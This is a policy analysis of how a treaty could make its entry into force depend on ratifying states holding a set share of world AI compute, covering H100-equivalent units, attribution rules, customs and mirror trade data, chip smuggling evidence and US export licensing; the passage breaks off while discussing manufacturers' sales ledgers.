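# Measuring and certifying national AI compute for a treaty's entry into force

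## What a compute threshold in a treaty would measure

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI systems. Several draft international treaties would limit what anyone may do with those chips, and every treaty needs a rule for when it takes effect. One possible rule is that the treaty takes effect once the states that have joined it hold, say, 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. Applying this rule would require working out how much compute each state has and announcing when the members' total has passed 60 per cent.

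A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. First, its representative signs the treaty, which signals an intention to join. Later, after any approval its own law requires, the state ratifies the treaty by submitting a formal document, the instrument of ratification, in which it accepts the treaty's obligations. It submits this document to the depositary, an official or government that receives ratifications and tells the other states about them. The treaty enters into force when it becomes binding on the states that have ratified it, and the condition for this is normally written in the treaty itself.

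The European convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law has ordinary rules for entry into force. Signatories deposit their instruments with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe (Council of Europe, 2024). Once five signatories have ratified, including at least three Council of Europe member states, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The Secretary General must notify the states concerned of that date. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch government's Treaty Database, on its page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories and only that one ratification, so the convention is not in force. It needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states, because the EU is not a member state.

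Counting signatories gives each one equal weight. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino have all signed, and their four ratifications would bring the convention into force even if the United States, which has also signed, did not ratify. That is tolerable in a convention under which each party mostly regulates conduct at home, but it is a poor fit for a treaty that restrains something only a few states do on a large scale. Small states could bring such a treaty into force without the states that have the chips, and a state with many chips might refuse to ratify for fear of restraining only itself.

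The fear has some basis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, estimates that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, it estimates that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

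Weighting states by a resource addresses that fear, because no state is bound until states holding enough of the resource have ratified. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases used a share of emissions, and shipping conventions use a share of the world's merchant tonnage. But if the threshold is 60 per cent of world compute, any state that holds more than 40 per cent can keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

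### The formula, and the half of it that nobody has to report

Call the compute of all ratifying states R and the compute of all other states N. The ratifiers' share S is then

S = R / (R + N)

and the treaty enters into force when S reaches the threshold T. The denominator, R + N, is world compute.

R is easier to measure than N because states that want the treaty can declare their compute, open their records and let inspectors in. N covers the states that have not joined, which have no obligation under the treaty to report their compute, admit inspectors or answer officials' questions. Some may be hostile to the treaty and see a reason to mislead. If a state outside the treaty hides chips, N will appear smaller and the ratifiers' share larger, so the treaty could take effect too early. If it exaggerates its stock, it could delay the treaty's entry into force.

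Suppose, for illustration, that R is exactly 6 million units of compute and N is estimated at 4 million, give or take 1 million. The ratifiers' share is then estimated at 60 per cent, but it could be anywhere from 55 per cent (6 out of 11) to 67 per cent (6 out of 9). If T is 60 per cent, nobody could tell whether the ratifiers had reached it. Now suppose that another state with 2 million units ratifies, leaving the outsiders with an estimated 2 million, still give or take 1 million. The share is now between 73 and 89 per cent, which is above T despite the same uncertainty about the outsiders' compute.

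The figures also need a date. Chip stocks grow and their make-up changes, so a share that was correct in January may be wrong by December even if no further state ratifies. A treaty that refers only to "world compute" leaves open whether that means compute at signature, at the latest ratification or in a fixed reference year.

### Adding up unlike chips

An AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, is a processor built for AI training and use, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips. In their legal definition, Scher and colleagues describe AI chips as integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations. They add that other hardware may count if its owner can effectively repurpose it, and they leave more precise wording to an annex. They concede that there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips.

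They avoid the problem by regulating capacity. Any cluster of chips that could train or run AI is monitored if it exceeds the capacity of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, whatever the chips' makers call them. That is probably enough for deciding which buildings to inspect, but calculating a national total also requires deciding whether to include the graphics cards in a few million gaming computers. The drafters of a compute threshold would need a list of chip models, a minimum cluster size below which no country's hardware counts, or both.

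They would also need a common unit, since a count of chips would give an old processor the same weight as a new one several times as fast. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which is the capacity of one H100. A chip that performs twice as many operations per second as an H100 counts as two.

A chip's speed depends on whether it works with numbers written in 16 binary digits (bits) or in 8. The shorter numbers are less precise, but many chips handle them about twice as fast. Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed, at which an H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates trends in AI, instead uses peak 8-bit speed in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. When it launched that data set, it estimated cumulative world capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Below, H100e refers to the 8-bit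 version unless the text specifies 16-bit.

Suppose a country has 3,400 chips of three models. One is the H100, which performs roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The ratings of the other two are assumed for this example. The newer chip performs 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or half as many 16-bit operations. The older chip performs 600 trillion of either kind per second, because it runs no faster on shorter numbers.

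| Chip | Number | H100e per chip (8-bit) | Total (8-bit) | H100e per chip (16-bit) | Total (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Newer chip (assumed) | 400 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| Older chip (assumed) | 2,000 | 0.3 | 600 | 0.6 | 1,200 |
| All | 3,400 | | 2,600 | | 3,200 |

The same hardware comes to 2,600 H100e by 8-bit speed or 3,200 by 16-bit speed, a difference of 23 per cent that comes entirely from the choice of unit. That choice cancels out of the formula only if ratifiers and outsiders own the same mix of chips. Suppose this country is the only outsider and the ratifiers hold 4,000 H100s. Their share is 61 per cent by 8-bit speed and 56 per cent by 16-bit speed, so with a 60 per cent threshold the treaty is in force under the first unit but not the second. States whose chips do relatively well at one precision will notice during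 the negotiations that the unit affects their share.

Both units are based on rated speed, the manufacturer's figure for a chip's peak performance. Memory, networking and software quality determine how much of that speed an operator gets. Scher and colleagues think memory matters for training, though less than speed. They added a memory limit to their definition of a monitored cluster to stop developers from spreading a forbidden training run over many small sites. An earlier web version of their draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, used speed alone.

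### Which country a chip counts for

If an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia with 100,000 H100e and rents all of it to a Chinese company, the compute is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. If Malaysia and China ratify and the United States does not, the site counts towards the ratifiers' total under a rule based on location or use, but towards the non-ratifiers' total under a rule based on ownership. In a close case, moving 100,000 H100e from one total to the other could decide whether the treaty enters into force.

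The example is hypothetical, but companies often use chips they don't own. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick and two co-authors, 2026) describes Chinese companies that remotely use AI chips outside China, a practice the US Commerce Department issued a rule against in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) warns that most developers of frontier AI do not own the chips they use. Ranking countries by the chips their firms own could therefore give quite different results from ranking them by the chips their AI developers use.

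Use is also the hardest of these to define. According to Bresnick and his co-authors, American-owned data centres rent capacity to firms that offer Chinese AI models worldwide, and at least 16 such firms headquartered outside China offer the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When one of them runs that model for a customer in Brazil, the "user" of the chip might be the firm, the developer or the customer. Ownership can be unclear too, as with subsidiaries, joint ventures and leased equipment. Location looks simplest, but it credits a host state with compute that foreigners own and may control from abroad.

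Several states can have obligations concerning the same chip, but the chip should count toward only one state's share of world compute. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third, for work that their draft would prohibit. They make each state responsible for preventing the part that happens under its authority. That rule is sensible for a prohibition, but if it were used to calculate shares, it would credit the same chip to three states, and the national figures would add up to more than the world total. The drafters of a threshold must therefore choose whether to assign chips by location, ownership or use, and apply that choice to ratifiers and outsiders alike.

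### Entry into force in the existing drafts

"Compute threshold" already has another meaning in AI policy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes the proposals as setting an amount of training compute and regulating any AI system above it. This kind of threshold determines which systems a treaty regulates and does not affect when the treaty enters into force.

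For example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would ban AI systems whose development takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and regulate those above 10^21. Its entry-into-force clause has no compute requirement. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second state deposits its instrument of ratification with the Secretary-General of the United Nations, so two states with no data centres could bring it into force.

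The web version of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft has fifteen articles. None of them sets a condition for entry into force, although several deadlines run from that date. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party must submit a register of its larger chip clusters, with the location, type and quantity of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. This is nearly the record a certifier would want for R, but it is due only after entry into force, so it cannot help decide whether the treaty has started. A compute-weighted treaty would have to collect such registers earlier, perhaps along with each instrument of ratification. There would be no register of the outsiders' compute. Scher and colleagues do urge states to use their intelligence services and share information voluntarily before the agreement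 takes effect, to build some confidence about the clusters in other countries.

Their revised draft also deals with the unequal weight of states much more bluntly, by naming the United States and China as initial members of the council that governs the agreement and giving each a veto. Naming the indispensable states requires no measurement, but it fixes the list at drafting, and which states are indispensable might change as the industry does.

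No treaty in force or published draft appears to make entry into force depend on a share of compute. Any assessment of whether such a clause could work must therefore rely on the available data on chips and on experience with treaties that used other measures.

### Measuring, reviewing and certifying

The Secretary General of the Council of Europe needs no expertise to know when five signatories have ratified. A depositary under a compute-weighted treaty would receive the same kind of documents but could not tell from them whether the compute condition was met. Three more jobs would have to be done before the depositary could announce the treaty's entry into force, and different people might do each.

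Measuring means producing a figure for each state, in H100e, on a fixed date and under a fixed rule about location, ownership or use. The state itself, a customs office, a chip maker or an analyst with satellite images can do this. Reviewing means checking that figure, and is done by someone who did not produce it and who can ask for the evidence behind it. Certifying means formally finding that S has reached T. Unlike an estimate, this finding determines the date on which states become legally bound.

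Doing one of these jobs well does not guarantee the others. A certificate can be right despite poor measurements if the ratifiers are far enough above the threshold, but even excellent measurements cannot bring the treaty into force if nobody has the authority to act on them. The treaty could give that authority to the depositary, a panel of experts or a vote of the ratifying states. Under the European convention, however, the depositary's task is to receive documents and send notices, and nothing in the notification clause lets the Secretary General question a state's figures. If the treaty does not name a certifier, a state that ratified on the understanding that 60 per cent of world compute would be covered could dispute the arithmetic and deny that the treaty binds it.

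## Customs records of chip and server trade

Almost every state, whether or not it has joined a treaty on AI, records the goods that cross its border, because it taxes some of them and publishes statistics on the rest. Customs records therefore cover N, the compute of states outside the treaty, as well as R. Most shipments are recorded in both the country of departure and the country of arrival. But the records give the value of goods in broad categories, and an analyst has to make several assumptions to convert these values to H100e.

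### From declared value to H100-equivalents

When a server enters a country, the importer declares its value and its product code. Customs services worldwide take the first six digits of that code from the Harmonized System (HS), which the World Customs Organization maintains, and many countries add digits of their own. No six-digit code is specific to AI. Bare AI chips, graphics cards and finished servers fall under separate codes, each of which also covers ordinary electronics.

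Analysts disagree about which customs codes to add up. The Federal Reserve staff note *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) uses three. Weber and Laha's *Marginalizing Europe* (2026), a study of China's trade for the German Council on Foreign Relations, uses four. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data platform OEC, uses two, and Weber and Laha leave out the one it uses for servers.

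| HS code | Main contents | Federal Reserve | Weber and Laha | OEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Servers, desktop computers, workstations, network storage | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8473.30 | Graphics cards, motherboards, disk drives, fans | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8542.31 | Processors of all kinds | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8542.32 | Memory chips | No | Yes | No |

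Weber and Laha's four codes are broad. China imported goods worth €340 billion under them in 2025. At about $31,000 per H100, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' figures, that sum would have bought more than 10 million chips, while Epoch AI puts the world total at more than 15 million. Most of the money must have gone on other goods, and Weber and Laha say they do not know what share was for AI.

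Longer national codes help somewhat. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to sort the ten-digit US codes by relevance to AI, and found that AI-related goods made up 23 per cent of US imports in 2025. But his category covers all goods used to build and run AI infrastructure, so it is still much wider than chips.

Once the analyst has settled on the codes, the calculation is short:

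compute = V × a × c / p

V is the declared value and a is the fraction of it from AI servers. Dividing Va by p, the declared value per AI chip (including that chip's share of the server around it), gives the number of chips. Multiplying that number by c, the average capacity of a chip in H100e, gives compute.

*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the United States imported computer processing units worth $143.2 billion in the first half of 2026. The table applies the formula to that sum, using assumed values of a, p and c for illustration.

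| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared value (V) | $143.2bn | $143.2bn | $143.2bn |
| AI servers' fraction (a) | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Value per chip (p) | $60,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Number of chips | 1.4 million | 2.3 million | 3.2 million |
| H100e per chip (c) | 2.0 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Compute | 2.9 million H100e | 5.2 million H100e | 8.1 million H100e |

None of the assumptions looks unreasonable, but the highest result is almost three times the lowest. Some of this error cancels when the analyst calculates each country's share. If p is 20 per cent too high for every country, every country's compute is underestimated by the same proportion and the shares do not change.

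The error does not cancel when countries buy different chips, and price does not track speed reliably. Google designs its TPUs largely for its own use, so their value at the border need not be close to the price of an Nvidia chip with the same rating. The mix of chips also changes fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their total compute doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. A value of c that was correct in June was therefore out of date by September. *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, describes a data set of shipments and total compute for the major chip designers, which could supply a better world average but would not show which country received the faster chips.

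### Starting from Taiwan

An advanced AI chip consists of several pieces of silicon and stacks of fast memory, which a factory joins into a single unit in a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI, the leading process for this is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so an analyst can start with Taiwan's exports and follow them outwards instead of searching the import records of some two hundred countries. The national figures also cannot add up to more than what Taiwan packaged plus the much smaller amount packaged elsewhere.

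Following the chips outwards is harder because many pass through other countries on the way. A firm may ship packaged chips from Taiwan to Mexico, where workers build them into servers, and then send the servers to the United States. Waugh finds that Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of American trade in AI-related products, and that Mexico is important for both imports and exports. Suppose an American company imports chips worth $30 million from Taiwan, sends them to Mexico and gets them back inside servers worth $45 million. US import records show $75 million of goods, but the country has gained only the $45 million of servers. The analyst has to subtract the $30 million of chips exported to Mexico. Such subtractions are growing, as US exports of AI-related goods were 35 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

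Mexico's own figures need the same treatment. Its imports under the Federal Reserve's three codes roughly tripled, from $1.4 billion in May 2024 to $4.4 billion in May 2025. Much of this equipment was probably bound for the United States, so counting only imports would overstate how much compute Mexico acquired.

Malaysia's imports are harder to interpret because the country both hosts data centres and re-exports goods. Tom's Hardware, citing Taiwanese trade data, reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million in March 2024 and $3.4 million the year before that. The outlet asked whether Malaysia was building a cloud industry or serving as a conduit to China. Taiwan's export records do not show which, because they list only the first destination.

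The United Nations trade database, the usual starting point for worldwide comparisons, does not list Taiwan by name and puts most of the island's trade under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified". An analyst who downloads the data by country can therefore miss the most important exporter. The Federal Reserve used Taiwan's own statistics for its detailed comparison of American and Taiwanese records.

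### Epoch AI's estimate of national shares

Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Imports explorer on 27 October 2026 and updated it on 12 November. The explorer combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. These are the closest figures so far to the national shares that a compute threshold would need.

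They differ greatly from the raw customs figures. Summed over January to July 2025, the Federal Reserve's monthly figures give the United States 40 per cent of world imports under the three codes, and China with Hong Kong 25 per cent. The difference in periods does not explain the gap, because the American share under these codes was even lower in earlier years (24 per cent in January 2022). The gap more likely arises because the codes include a great deal of ordinary computer equipment, which China buys in large quantities, and because the same amount of money buys less compute in China. Most of the work in producing a customs-based estimate is therefore correcting the records, and a certifier would have to approve the corrections as well as the records themselves.

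*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the explorer, puts the American share of compute added in the first half of 2026 at 78 per cent, and China's share at 18 per cent when counting chips instead of capacity. The report wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so its figures should be checked.

The 18 per cent figure for China's share of chips is plausible. If China received 18 per cent of the chips but 10 per cent of the compute, its average chip had about half the capacity of the average chip elsewhere, which fits a country that export controls have pushed towards weaker models. The 78 per cent figure for the United States is plausible too. Epoch AI estimates that world compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that pace nearly two-fifths of the total arrived in the latest six months. If the US share was 78 per cent in those months and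 72 per cent overall, it was about 68 per cent before 2026. However, 何 also mentions an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the United States held about 75 per cent of frontier capacity at the end of 2025. The two estimates might measure different things, such as chips by location and chips by owner. If a treaty's threshold were 70 per cent, the United States alone would have reached it at the end of 2025 under the 75 per cent estimate but not under the 68 per cent one.

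Epoch AI gives no ranges for the 72 and 10 per cent figures. In separate work, its median estimate is that chips smuggled into China through 2025 make up roughly a third of the country's compute. If the 10 per cent leaves those chips out, China's true share would be nearer 15 per cent. Re-exports could also distort the shares, since a re-exported server that was not deducted from Malaysia's total in the explorer would count for both Malaysia and the country where it ended up.

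### When two countries' records disagree

Statisticians check trade data by comparing the exporter's record of a flow with the importer's. These paired records, called mirror statistics, should in principle nearly match. Small differences arise because many countries include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not of exports, and because goods that leave in December may arrive in January.

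Trade between Taiwan and the United States is a good test because it is large and neither side has much reason to misreport it. The Federal Reserve published both sides' monthly figures. Their totals for January to July 2025, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

| HS code | US record of imports from Taiwan | Taiwan's record of exports to the US |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | 27.6 | 19.1 |
| 8471.80 | 8.8 | 32.7 |
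| 8473.30 | 23.0 | 9.6 |
| All three | 59.4 | 61.5 |

The totals agree to within 4 per cent, but the figures for individual codes differ widely. Taiwan recorded almost four times as much trade under 8471.80 as the United States did, probably because officials and traders at the two ends put the same machines under different codes. An analyst who looked only at that code would wrongly conclude that $24 billion of goods were missing.

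A gap between Malaysian and Chinese records is more suspicious. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The direction of the gap is consistent with smuggling, because a trader who takes American chips out of Malaysia without permission has a reason to disguise them when they leave, but less reason to do so when they arrive if China doesn't object to receiving them.

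Juniewicz calls the data "consistent with" smuggling, which is rightly cautious, because several things other than smuggling would leave a similar gap. China's customs service generally records the country where goods originated, while an exporter records the last destination it knows of. If a Malaysian factory built a server and sold it to a dealer in Singapore, who sold it on to a Chinese firm, the server could appear as a Malaysian export to Singapore and a Chinese import from Malaysia. A gap would also appear if the exporting and importing countries recorded the same goods under different codes, as happens between Taiwan and the United States. Freight and insurance can't plausibly account for a sixfold difference.

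Tariffs distort mirror statistics too. US records show fewer imports from China than China's records show exports to the US. *In What Ways Has U.S. Trade with China Changed?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that this shortfall grew by $25 billion in 2025. Vietnam's trade with the US shows a smaller discrepancy in the opposite direction. The post attributes part of the pattern to importers minimising tariffs, which were higher on Chinese goods. That explanation works less well for servers going from Malaysia to China, since both countries belong to a World Trade Organization agreement that removed duties on computers.

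Customs seizures show that some AI chip shipments are falsely declared. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport found 72 servers with AI chips that were declared as "computer components" and bound for another Asian destination, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another case that year, in which a shipment worth $12.2 million was declared as electric components. Statistics based on the Federal Reserve's three codes would have left out this second shipment but still included the first, since computer components probably fall under 8473.30.

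Individual shipment records can provide firmer proof than national totals, but they account for much less of the trade. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used such records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4 per cent of the $3.2 billion gap between the Malaysian and Chinese figures. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, which excludes any shipped under a vague label such as "computer components", and it says the true volume is almost certainly higher.

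For a treaty, the size of the gap may matter more than its cause. At $31,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion gap is roughly 100,000 H100e, which is well under 1 per cent of world compute and less than two months of Taiwan's shipments to Malaysia at the March 2025 rate. China's customs service recorded these servers, so a method that uses the importer's figures would count them as China's even if every one had been smuggled out of Malaysia, but the method would fail if the importing state also had a rule to evade.

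That situation may already exist. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. A firm that brought some of them across without approval would have reason to avoid mainland customs officers as well.

### Compute that border records miss

The Hong Kong stockpile also raises a problem of definition. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the stockpile amounts to about 600,000 H100e, six times the Malaysian gap. Hong Kong is part of China but keeps its own customs records. If a treaty's figures for China include Hong Kong, the chips count towards China's total as soon as they arrive, unless the treaty counts only installed chips. In that case, they count towards no country's total until they are installed. Customs records do not show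 whether a chip is in a warehouse or a data centre.

Customs records do not cover chips that stay in the country where they were made. The main case is Huawei's sales within China, which are why Epoch AI has to add production data to its trade data. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, but Huawei's chips make up a larger share of China's total than of the world's. Trade data for the United States would have the same gap if factories there began to package large numbers of chips for American data centres.

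Trade records also measure flows, while a treaty would need a measure of the stock. They show when a chip arrives but not when it fails or is retired, so a running total since 2022 includes some hardware that no longer works. Growth keeps this error small for now. If the stock grows 2.6-fold each year, the stock of three years ago is about 6 per cent of today's, and even scrapping all of it would barely change countries' shares. If growth slowed, retirements would matter more and would lower the shares of the countries that had bought earliest.

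Customs data fit only a rule that assigns chips by location, because the importer named on a form may be a dealer or a subsidiary. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports. C4ADS examined the company and found a network of owners who may have ties to China. Under a rule based on ownership, the assignment of roughly 150,000 H100e would depend on whether those ties exist.

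### Which shares customs data can settle

Customs data can show whether the treaty's threshold has been met despite most of these errors, because the American share is so large. Epoch AI puts it at 72 per cent. If the threshold were 60 per cent and the United States ratified, the ratifiers would fall short only if a sixth of the chips attributed to it were elsewhere. If it did not ratify, all other states together would have 28 per cent, and the estimate would have to be wrong by 32 points for them to reach the threshold. A 60 per cent threshold has a flaw, though, because it would let the United States bring the treaty into force alone.

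Customs records are a poor guide to China's share of world compute because they capture smuggled chips, domestic production and China's weaker mix of chip models badly. That share matters if drafters want a threshold that other countries cannot reach without China. The threshold would have to be above 90 per cent of world compute if China has 10 per cent, but only above 85 per cent if China has 15. Drafters would need other evidence to set it.

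For Malaysia, Vietnam, Mexico and Singapore, customs data give little more than an upper limit, which is everything that arrived and was not shown to have left. Weber and Laha regard Vietnam as an even more important transit point for chips than Malaysia, although the Malaysian route has had more attention. The problem is milder for members of the European Union, where goods move between countries without customs declarations. A server that enters at Rotterdam may run in Frankfurt. The records work for the EU as a bloc, so they would be adequate for a treaty that the EU joined as one party with a single compute figure, but not for one that counted the Netherlands and Germany separately. Taiwan's own stock consists of chips that were never exported, so estimating it means subtracting one very large number from another, and a small percentage error in either would make the result unreliable.

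## Export licences and manufacturers' shipment records

Export licences and chip makers' sales ledgers list the chip model, the quantity and the buyer. A customs form gives a shipment's value and a broad product code, so an analyst has to guess which chips were inside. However, the licences and ledgers are confidential, and the US government and a few companies hold most of them.

### What a licence records

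An export licence is a government's permission to send specified goods to a specified buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the licences for AI chips. Exporters apply on a form, where they describe the item and state its quantity, its value, the consignee (the firm that takes delivery) and the end user (the firm that will use the chips, which may be different). The bureau estimates in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) that the form takes about half an hour to complete.

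Anyone who knows the model and quantity of chips can calculate their compute by multiplying the quantity by each chip's rating, without relying on prices, which can mislead badly. For example, Nvidia designed a slow chip, the H20, to comply with US export controls on China. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025. These were equal to about 220,000 H100e, at about $82,000 per H100e. An analyst who knew only the $18 billion, and divided it by the $31,000 price of an H100, would have estimated 580,000 H100e.

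An export licence sets a maximum, and the buyer may take less or nothing. The United States lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, but China then restricted imports and sales did not resume. The H200 followed a similar course. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a rule of January 2026, ended the Bureau's presumption of refusal for H200 exports to China and introduced case-by-case review. It also capped these shipments at half of those to US customers. H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval. Because US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, these chips have already reached their destination under US rules, but not under Chinese rules.

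An official has to match the licence to a shipment to find out how much the buyer received. Exporters in the United States quote the licence number when they declare goods leaving the country. However, US rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, and a server shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia doesn't go through US customs. The official would need Taiwan's customs records or the seller's records for that server.

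### US rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was there, wherever it took delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had restated the rule on headquarters and parents in May guidance. The November rule extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the transaction.

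The same rule covers rented compute for the first time. The Bureau had held since 2009 that export controls did not apply to cloud computing, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

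Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If a treaty assigned chips by use, the licence files would be valuable because customs forms don't name a data centre's tenants. But they will cover only some tenants from embargoed countries. Nanos, Patel and Sherman point out in *No Red Flags* (2026) that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

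Most AI chips still reach their buyers without a licence.

| Flow of chips | US licence record | Seller's record |
|---|---|---|
| To a data centre in the United States | None | Yes |
| To a German company in Germany | None | Yes |
| To an American company in Malaysia | Exporter's report, no licence | Yes |
| To a Malaysian company in Malaysia | Licence, since November 2026 | Yes |
| H200s to a company in China | Licence | Yes |
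| Huawei chips sold within China | None | Huawei's only |
| Servers that a dealer smuggles into China | None for the last leg | First buyer only |

The first row of the table is by far the largest flow, but there are smaller gaps too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes rules from 2023 that exempted consumer chips and let exporters of some slightly slower chips notify the Bureau instead of applying for a licence. The same law firm's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes a later programme that let approved data centres receive chips under one general authorisation.

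The rules may change again soon, because the Bureau is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027 and its suspension of stricter controls on affiliates of blacklisted companies ends on 10 January. Some orders will never be delivered, even if they are licensed or need no licence. Nanos and his co-authors cite a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

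### The rule that would have counted compute by country

The United States once planned something close to a national compute account. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The rule would have capped total imports from 2025 to 2027 at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for most countries outside a group of close allies, with more available through approved companies.

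To apply the cap, the Bureau would have had to keep a running total for each country, in capacity instead of dollars. The total would have had gaps, because the allies had no cap and small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer, did not count towards the cap. It would also have depended on the unit used. The assumed older chip in the first section's example would score 0.6 of an H100 in TPP, twice its score in the 8-bit unit.

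Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. The Bureau never enforced the original rule, so no such totals exist.

### Who may see the files

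The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the Commerce Department from publishing licence applications and decisions unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release is in the national interest. Congressional committees with jurisdiction can obtain the files on request but must generally keep them confidential. A law of August 2025, the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, added a yearly report to Congress on licence applications for exports to blacklisted entities in China and other embargoed countries. The report identifies the applicant, the item, the end user, the value and the decision, but the company-level details stay confidential. The law does not cover licences for exports to other buyers, such as an ordinary cloud company in Malaysia. The public gets only aggregate statistics, which cannot be used to count chips by model.

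A treaty's certifier would therefore have no right to see American licence files. The Secretary could release national totals without a new law by finding that their release served the national interest, but could also decline.

Other governments also license exports. Taiwan's system matters most in principle, given its role in packaging AI chips. Taiwan requires permits to export "strategic high-tech commodities", and in June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, on its list of controlled buyers. In the European Union, national authorities issue licences under a common regulation and the Commission publishes yearly totals. Japan's trade ministry runs its own system. But Europe and Japan mostly buy AI chips, and their export licences record only the chips that leave again. China's import approvals might be more useful than its export licences. If officials in Beijing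 decide which firms may import H200s, they presumably have a list of firms and quantities, though outsiders could not easily check it.

### The seller's ledger

Chip makers record their sales for billing, warranties and repairs, even if no government asks them to. Each data-centre processor or server has its own serial number. The records also include domestic sales, so they cover the large American total that export licences miss.

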